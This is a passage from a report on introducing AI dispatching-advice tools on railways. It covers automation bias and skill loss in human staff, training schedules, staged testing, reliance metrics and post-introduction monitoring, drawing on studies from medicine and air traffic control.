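Recent trials with doctors suggest that general knowledge of AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

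Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with correct advice, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

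Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether the course helped. Bad advice still had a large effect on them. Professional experience also protects only partly against bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

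Information about the AI's reliability, shown at the moment of decision, can supplement training. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

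The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. A railway could copy the traffic light only if it had a second source that did not share the dispatching tool's errors.

### How staff lose a skill they no longer use

A dispatcher who accepts good recommendations every day gets less practice at comparing alternatives, remembering local constraints and working out how one delayed train will affect the next. They may not notice the loss, because the tool keeps producing good results. Bainbridge (1983) discussed in *Ironies of Automation* how automation can increase problems with human operators when it leaves them responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator has to take over when the work is hardest, perhaps after months without practice.

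The skills people lose depend on which tasks they stop doing. In one experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people whose aid carried out repairs for them did not improve at stabilising the system by hand, unlike people with less automated aids. They kept getting better at diagnosing faults, probably because they still checked the aid's diagnoses. By contrast, in a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots could still fly well by hand but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

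Direct evidence of skill loss among railway staff is missing. The Swedish and Dutch studies of GoA2 identified it as a risk but did not measure it. Measuring it would require testing dispatchers without the tool before it is introduced and again after months of use.

Medical research has come closer to such a test. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

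The study was observational, so it can show that detection fell after the centres introduced AI, but not that the doctors had lost skill. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients differed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but others may have remained. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not change significantly.

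In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
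| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. This is evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but the margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points. Experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The Norwegian study followed the same doctors throughout, but it also lacked a separate comparison group, and a few inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period.

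The two studies justify regular practice and skill measurement on a railway more than they justify alarm. A dispatcher who uses a tool for five years may lose more or less skill than a doctor does in a few months.

### Three ways to keep in practice

Suppose a control centre has 40 dispatchers and wants each to get about 16 hours of practice a year. The tool normally saves ten minutes of train delay per hour at each desk. Twice a shift, for 200 shifts, each dispatcher makes their own plan before seeing the tool's advice, which adds two and a half minutes to each conflict.

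| Method | Yearly cost for all 40 | What it trains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four half-shifts without the tool | 6,400 minutes of extra train delay | Real traffic and phone calls | A quiet day offers little practice |
| Four four-hour simulator sessions | 640 staff hours, plus instructors | Rare disruptions and sudden failures | Pressure and local detail may be unrealistic |
| Own decision before seeing the advice | About 670 hours of work at the desk | Regular planning in small amounts | The rest of the tool is still available |

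Simulator training takes about as many hours as having staff make their own decision before they see the tool's advice, but only the simulator hours can be rostered in advance. Deciding first takes time from live traffic, so staff should choose conflicts that leave them time to spare. *Show me the evidence* (2026) places this method among those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, but Gajos and Mamykina found that deciding first does not necessarily help people learn.

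It makes sense to train staff for failures and disruptions in the simulator, and to have them occasionally plan without the tool's advice to keep their routine skill in use. Half-shifts without the tool can then briefly test whether this practice carries over to real traffic. The railway should schedule these half-shifts for moderate traffic and agree when to turn the tool back on.

### Training that railways already provide

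Published figures on how many hours dispatchers train on AI tools are hard to find. The real programmes described here mainly teach driving, signalling or the use of other new equipment, but they show how railways organise practice and assessment.

The Polish operator PKP Intercity has one of the clearest schedules for simulator training. According to Railway News' *PKP Intercity & SIM Factor*, its driver licensing course lasts nearly two months and includes simulator training. Candidates for the driver's certificate must also train in a simulator after at least 480 hours of supervised driving, and the state examination uses simulators. Every year, all active drivers must attend a session where instructors assess their reactions and how well they follow the rules.

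Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers (2026), in *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material*, describe a Dutch course for driving trains remotely. Qualified drivers read a briefing, received spoken instruction and then made three runs with a trainer beside them and a safety driver on the train. They quickly learned the basics but still had trouble judging distances, braking to a target and understanding the situation around the train. Braakman and colleagues suggest that more targeted training or better equipment may solve these problems.

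Parapolitika reports that about 300 drivers in Greece are due to learn the European Train Control System within six months and take a simulator examination. Euro2day's *Hellenic Railways is acquiring 14 new training simulators* describes contracts for six driver simulators and eight traffic control simulators for station masters. These will cover normal and disrupted traffic, so staff could also use them to practise working without a decision support tool.

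Deutsche Bahn is opening a digital training centre for signallers in Hamburg that combines conventional signalling equipment with simulations, according to immersivelearning.news' *Aus- und Weiterbildung mit Virtual-Reality-Simulationen*. Signallers are also learning to send drivers written orders digitally. By 5 July 2026, 56.9% of these orders were digital and training was more than 13% ahead of plan, according to DB InfraGO's *Informationen zur bundesweit freiwilligen Nutzung* (2026). Deutsche Bahn required train companies in the trial to train their drivers and keep the fallback procedure working. The same requirements would suit an AI tool.

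METRO Magazine reported that a US federal certification rule is meant to ensure that dispatchers receive periodic training on operating rules and new technology. A railway could include exercises in which the tool fails, but certification alone does not show that a dispatcher can recognise bad advice.

General AI awareness courses have a different purpose from training on a specific tool. Opus Kinetic's two-day course, *AI for Engineers, Decision Makers and Operators in Rail*, covers machine learning, data governance and uses such as traffic management. It could help managers choose a tool, or help a company meet its AI literacy duty under EU law, but it cannot replace practice with the recommendations, gaps and failures that staff will meet at their own desks.

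### A year's plan for 40 dispatchers

This plan assumes that in the fourth month a control centre introduces a tool that recommends train orders. The hours are a starting point, and the centre should change them if too many people fail a test or nearly everyone passes easily.

| Month | Training | Hours per dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test in the simulator without the tool | 3 |
| 2 | What the tool uses and cannot see | 4 |
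| 2–3 | Judging recorded recommendations | 6 |
| 3 | Failures and taking over, together with signallers | 6 |
| 4–5 | First live use with a coach | 8, at the desk |
| 6, 9 and 12 | Refresher: half without the tool, half with hidden failures | 9 in total |
| When needed | Retraining after one major update | 3 |

Each dispatcher spends 31 hours away from the desk, or 1,240 hours for all 40. With another 10% for repeated tests, the centre needs 1,364 hours of cover. Four people train at a time, so ten runs of each session would be enough if everyone attended and passed. The centre schedules 12, which leaves eight places for people who miss a session because of illness or leave, or who need another attempt.

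The 12 runs require 372 instructor hours, and the coaches need another 320. Cover brings the total to 2,056 hours, or about 1.3 full-time posts if one person works 1,600 hours a year. This excludes the signallers' time and the time spent writing scenarios. If the budget pays only for the instructors, managers will have to take dispatchers away from busy desks or cancel sessions.

Nobody should use the recommendations with live traffic before passing the first three exercises. A dispatcher who returns after more than six weeks away should do a short refresher first. The centre should pay particular attention to relief staff, who can easily forget how to use the tool, as some did at Willesden Green. Every shift should include at least two people who have passed the unaided test in the past four months.

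The amount of retraining after an update should depend on what has changed. A new colour or button may need only a short demonstration. Moving recommendations into the main dispatching screens, as DB InfraGO has planned, changes the procedure even if the advice stays the same. Railway Gazette International reports that full integration should follow by the end of 2027, so German dispatchers may have to relearn parts of the procedure more than once.

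Staff also need new exercises when the model changes. Suppose the centre runs 1,000 past conflicts through the old and new versions and gets different recommendations in 60. Instructors can choose 20 of these, including some in which the new version is worse, and mix them with cases that have not changed. Dispatchers then practise recognising when their old habits still work. Running the exercise 12 times, in two three-hour sessions a day, takes six working days. The old version should stay in use until everyone on the next week's roster has passed.

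Monthly updates of this size would require 36 hours of retraining per dispatcher each year, more than the 31 hours in the entire plan. The railway should agree with the supplier to combine major changes into one or two releases a year and install urgent security fixes separately.

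## Testing before introduction and monitoring afterwards

Training prepares staff for the errors instructors anticipate. A railway also has to find out which errors the tool makes with local traffic and how staff respond to them. It can do this in stages, starting with tests that cannot affect any train.

### Five stages and who may stop them

The limits in this table are examples. The railway should set its own before each stage begins, and people outside the project team should have the power to stop the stage.

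| Stage | What it can show | Who may stop it | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Whether the tool finds good plans in time | Technical lead | Fewer than 90% of peak-hour calculations give a usable plan |
| Silent running beside live work | How reliable the live data is, and how many alerts staff would get | Control centre manager | Over 2% of closures wrong, or more than one alert per desk every ten minutes |
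| Simulator with planted errors | Whether staff notice bad advice | Human factors specialist | Staff follow over 20% of bad advice, or do worse than without the tool |
| Limited live trial | How staff use the tool under real pressure | Any dispatcher or signaller at once; the safety manager permanently | Advice that breaks a safety rule, or more delay than in comparable shifts without the tool |
| Staggered introduction | Whether the results hold elsewhere | Operations director | A centre misses its targets for four weeks |

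**Replay.** When the tool is tested on past days, it should receive only what staff knew at each moment. If a track closed at 10.00 but staff entered the closure at 10.40, a replay that includes it from 10.00 gives the tool information it would not have had until 10.40. The test days should include severe disruptions and exclude days used to train the model. As an example of a technical target, Zieger and Richta suggest that at least 90% of peak-time calculations should come within 10% of the best possible plan. Their software discards plans outside that 10% limit, so even if it met the target, up to one peak-time calculation in ten could produce no new advice.

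Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, has used replays of past traffic in Project Bluebird, which develops AI agents that direct aircraft themselves. According to Aerospace America, in a replay of traffic over London, an agent directed aircraft between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers directed those in the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's work.

The agents also failed the radar exams that NATS sets its trainees. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, a NATS researcher explains that the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. The team blamed a lack of processing power and planned to improve the code and retest it. A replay that gave the agent unlimited time would have hidden this problem.

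In silent running, the tool works with live data and records its advice, but staff do not see it. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* describes Bluebird's plan for such "shadow trials", in which researchers would compare the agents' decisions with those of controllers. The comparison works best for single decisions. Once a dispatcher sends trains in a different order from the one the tool recommended, the tool's next recommendation responds to traffic that its own plan would not have produced. Adding up its predicted savings over a whole day would therefore be misleading.

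Silent running, in which the tool runs on live operations but staff don't see its output, is a better test of alerts because real problems are as rare as they will be after introduction. The railway still has to search incident reports and recordings for problems the tool missed.

**Simulator tests.** The US Federal Railroad Administration paid for a framework for testing people and AI together, which the company Charles River Analytics completed in July 2025. *How one R&D firm aims to make human-AI systems testing more effective* (Dean, 2025) reports the project leader's statement that developers sometimes wait until operational testing to test how well image-recognition software works with its users. By then, it is often too late to change the algorithm much. Railways should therefore begin simulator tests with a prototype, even if they have to repeat them with the finished tool.

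AI4REALNET, the European project on AI for control rooms, has programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test whether the AI can withstand them, according to CORDIS. To test the staff, the railway also has to plant errors in the AI's advice, such as a train sequence based on an outdated closure. Each team should handle similar traffic with and without the tool, and half the teams should start without it.

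*A Human Factors Framework for Evaluating Digital Train Commands in Railway Operations* recommends combining simulator studies with interviews and asking people to think aloud as they work. It also warns that mistakes may become more likely while old and new procedures are both in use. Simulator tests should therefore include a dispatcher who has the new tool and a signaller who still works by phone.

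**Limited live trial.** The British train operator Avanti West Coast has begun a one-year trial of software that builds new timetables during disruption. A full year covers autumn leaves, winter weather and summer engineering work. But Railway News' *Avanti West Coast Tests CFMS Digital Optimisation One-Year Trial* notes that the time needed to generate a timetable was not disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the software is fast enough for dispatchers who have only a few minutes to act.

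DB InfraGO introduced its dispatching assistant region by region because too much was uncertain about its performance and staff acceptance for an immediate national launch. The regions differ widely in traffic, so comparing them does not isolate the tool's effect. A railway can get a fairer comparison by introducing the tool to centres in random order and using those still waiting as a control group. If delay falls by 8% at the first centre and by 5% at those still waiting, the tool probably accounts for about three percentage points of the first centre's reduction.

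Railways should also leave enough time between launches to correct mistakes. In 2017, Network Rail collected the lessons from its first traffic management schemes, at Cardiff and Romford, in a 33-page booklet. Modern Railways' *There is no situation so bad Government intervention can’t make it worse* called the findings "brutally honest". Such a review is most useful if the railway finishes it before the next launch.

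### Why the acceptance rate misleads

The share of recommendations that staff accept is a poor measure of how well they use a tool, though it is easy to calculate. Suppose two teams receive the same 200 recommendations, of which 160 are good and 40 are bad. Team A accepts all 160 good ones and 30 bad ones, while Team B accepts 140 good and 10 bad. In this example, rejecting bad advice always leads to a right decision and rejecting good advice to a wrong one. The last column shows how dispatchers handle the same conflicts without the tool.

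| | Team A | Team B | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 75% | – |
| Right decisions | 170 | 170 | 150 |
| Errors from following bad advice | 30 | 10 | – |
| Other errors | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Delay at 12 minutes per error from bad advice and 5 per other error | 360 min | 220 min | 250 min |

The two teams make the same number of right decisions, although they accept advice at different rates. All of team A's errors come from following bad advice, while two-thirds of team B's come from refusing good advice. Team A needs more time or practice to recognise bad advice, and team B needs to find out why it rejects good advice.

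Team A also causes more delay than dispatchers without the tool, even though it makes 20 more right decisions. This is because an error from bad advice causes more than twice as much delay as any other error in this example. If refusing good advice caused more delay than following bad advice, team A would cause less delay than team B.

Acceptance rates have another weakness, because they include cases in which the dispatcher would have chosen the same plan anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes two measures that deal with this by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice:

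- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of initial mistakes that people correct when the advice is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of initially right decisions that people keep when the advice is wrong.

Suppose both teams are initially right in 120 of the 160 cases with good advice and 30 of the 40 with bad advice. Team A corrects all 40 of its initial mistakes when the advice is good, but keeps only 10 of its 30 right decisions when the advice is bad, so it scores 100% and 33%. Team B corrects 20 of its 40 mistakes and keeps all 30 right decisions, so it scores 50% and 100%.

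Asking staff to decide first takes time and can change how they use the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this in some of its data by comparing people who received advice with a separate group who did not. If 40% of dispatchers without the tool choose a different plan from the one it recommends, but only 10% of those with the tool do, the advice has changed the decision in about three-quarters of the cases where it could. The method sets acceptance to zero when everyone in the group without advice already agrees with the AI. A railway should leave such cases out, because they cannot show whether staff would change their decisions to follow the advice.

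### Judging a plan that nobody tried

Before a railway uses a simulator to judge recommendations that staff rejected, it has to check the simulator by replaying decisions that staff carried out. If the simulator's delay estimates are typically wrong by two minutes, the railway cannot tell whether a plan that appears one minute better really was better. It should report such cases as undecided rather than as good or bad.

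If the simulator leaves out something important, dispatchers from another centre can compare the two plans without knowing which one came from the tool or what happened afterwards.

A live trial can avoid such estimates by switching the advice on and off at random for whole shifts and comparing total delay. This shows whether the tool helped overall, but not which recommendations were good. Switching it hour by hour would work less well, because preventing a delay at 8.50 also helps trains after 9.00, when the advice may be off.

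### What trust and satisfaction scores leave out

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more, and found that the correlation was quite low on average. A study by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, likewise found that trust questionnaires alone were not enough to predict how military aviators used automation. The aviators complied with it more when their mental workload was higher.

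A better questionnaire would not fully solve this. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question scale that responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people intend to rely on it, but they may be wrong to do so. If team A gave the tool the top score, the railway might take this as good news even though the team follows three-quarters of the tool's bad advice.

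Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, since staff may like a display that does not improve their decisions. The scores can still reveal frustration with a slow login or a badly placed window. To learn whether staff's trust matches the tool's accuracy, the railway could ask them to predict how many of the next 100 arrival forecasts made during disruption will be correct to within two minutes. If they expect 90 and only 60 are correct, they trust the tool too much in that situation.

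### What a trial without failures can prove

A tool may complete its trial without a serious failure and still be too dangerous to use. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule of three, a simple way for surgeons to estimate the remaining risk.

If each case has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

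*p* = 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in *n* test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This approximation works for more than about 30 cases. A camera that detects all 300 staged trespassers might still miss one in 100. To support a claim that it misses no more than one in 100,000, the railway would need to test it on 300,000 trespassers without a miss.

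The limit for safety integrity level 4 is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. To show by trial that equipment meets this limit, a railway would have to run it for 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take one machine about 34,000 years. Trials cannot provide that much evidence, so the railway has to analyse the design and keep an independent safeguard.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred images of one person crossing the track are closer to one case than to 300. The count has to start again after any update that could change how the tool fails. A control centre that receives 3,000 recommendations and a new model every month can never show from live use that any version fails less than once in 1,000.

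Tests of staff call for the same caution, because someone who catches all ten planted errors in a simulator could still miss up to 26% of such errors in the long run.

### What to monitor after introduction

Most of the experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used lay people, and few tracked how reliance changes over time. A railway therefore has to monitor its own staff for such changes.

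| Subject | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | How often staff confirm an old closure before accepting advice that depends on it | They may have confirmed it by phone |
| Response time | When staff acted, relative to both the alert and the deadline | They may have acted before the alert |
| Overrides | The situation, the reason and the estimated result | Staff may choose the quickest reason on the list |
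| Alert load | Alerts per desk in the busiest ten minutes, and how many needed action | A daily average hides peaks |
| Unaided performance | Delay in simulator sessions without the tool, twice a year | Staff may remember the scenario |
| Shifts | All these measures, compared for similar traffic | Small samples vary by chance |
| Updates | All these measures for four weeks before and after | Traffic may have changed as well |

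Air traffic control shows why a log of alerts is not enough. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 American facilities with voice recordings. At centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts or 91% of altitude warnings. At facilities that handle aircraft near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%.

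None of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, so these numbers may not indicate widespread disuse. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Many other alerts ended so quickly that the controller must already have solved the problem or it had resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary.

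Unanswered alerts may still carry some risk, even though the study found no errors among them. Judging by the percentages, there were between 375 and 540 such alerts, so by the rule of three, up to about 0.6 to 0.8% of them could still involve an error. A railway that copies the study's method should match the tool's log with route changes and phone calls. Otherwise, it could count a warning as ignored when the dispatcher had already changed the train order two minutes earlier.

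EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, recommends in its guidelines for conflict alerts that every alert be recorded and assessed to see whether it was justified. The guidelines distinguish *false alerts*, caused for example by radar reflections, from *nuisance alerts*, which follow the software's rules but are of no use to the controller. A railway could fix false alerts by correcting the data, but would have to change the rules to remove nuisance alerts. The guidelines also recommend reviewing controllers' practices and opinions regularly and after every change to the system. They do not show how many organisations follow these recommendations.

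The data needs monitoring as well as the staff. Richta writes that the connections supplying live data to an AI tool need almost continuous monitoring and maintenance, partly because of frequent security updates. If closure data stops arriving, the tool's advice can get worse even though staff appear to be working normally.

A stable acceptance rate after an update can be a warning sign. Suppose 95 of every 100 recommendations were good before the update and staff accepted 92. If only 88 are good after the update but staff still accept 92, they are following at least four bad recommendations in every 100.

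Override rates can differ between shifts by chance. If staff on a shift override 10% of the AI's recommendations in the long run, their rate in a sample of 100 will usually fall between about 4% and 16%. Managers should therefore wait for more data before treating a shift at 14% as different from one at 8%, unless there is an immediate danger.

Requiring hours of practice is also a weak substitute for testing how well staff work without the tool. British air traffic controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, according to Procter and Rouncefield. A similar rule would keep dispatchers at the desk, but if they spent most of those hours accepting the tool's advice, meeting the rule would not prove that they could still plan without it.

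### Responding to disuse and over-reliance

| Warning sign | Possible problem | What to check first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reject much of the advice that later proves good | Disuse | Whether the advice arrives in time and fits the procedure | Correct the timing or procedure, then show staff the replayed cases |
| Staff close the tool or clear alerts in batches | Disuse | How many alerts lead to action | Remove, regroup or reroute useless alerts |
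| Staff accept complicated advice within seconds | Over-reliance | Whether they had already made the same plan | Reduce the number of recommendations per person and practise the missed errors |
| Acceptance stays the same when important data is missing | Over-reliance | Whether the display shows the gap | Suspend advice that depends on the data |
| Delay in unaided tests rises by over 10% | Loss of skill | Whether the test became harder | Schedule more work without the tool |

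Setting a target for how often staff accept advice is a bad way to address disuse. It could push team B towards team A's habits, which in the example would add 140 minutes of delay. Staff who reject good advice about one junction may need to see what happened there, while their colleagues may need a faster computer.

If staff are following advice that could endanger someone, the railway should switch off that function before investigating. Someone with the authority to do this should be on duty at all times. Before staff use the function again, they should practise dealing with the error that caused the suspension. If the trouble began with an update, the railway should also be ready to restore the previous software version, provided it still works with the current data and has no serious security fault.

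### Collecting the data without fear of punishment

Logs show what staff pressed, but rarely why. In air traffic control, the Normal Operations Safety Survey described by ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, fills this gap. Trained observers watch controllers during ordinary shifts, but not during training or competence checks. Controllers can refuse to be observed, and the observers do not record names, dates or years of experience. Managers may use the results only for safety, not for punishment. Management and the controllers' association must both support the survey, and controllers receive the results.

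EUROCONTROL's *EUROSS Observation Results 2012* (2012) reports a similar programme that controllers and management set up together. From January to August, it collected 154 observations of everyday controlling, rather than of one particular tool, and measured how often controllers used practices already identified as good. On a railway, observers could count how often dispatchers look up the reason for a recommendation, confirm old data or ask a signaller for local knowledge.

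If dates are left out to keep the observations anonymous, nobody can tell whether staff changed their habits after an update, so the observers should at least record the software version. Staff may also check the AI's advice more carefully when someone is watching, and those who rarely check it may be the most likely to refuse to be observed. Logs cover everyone, but staff have more reason to fear them than anonymous observations.

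If only one dispatcher works the night shift, a log can identify that person even with names removed. The railway could combine results into groups of at least five people and have someone outside line management hold the detailed records. Its agreement on staff data should cover observations and simulator recordings as well as overrides.

Tests of individual competence cannot be anonymous, because the railway has to know who needs more training before returning to live traffic. Managers should keep these tests separate from routine monitoring and explain beforehand what happens if someone fails. If staff discover that an "anonymous" observation has led to a retest, they will probably refuse to be observed again.
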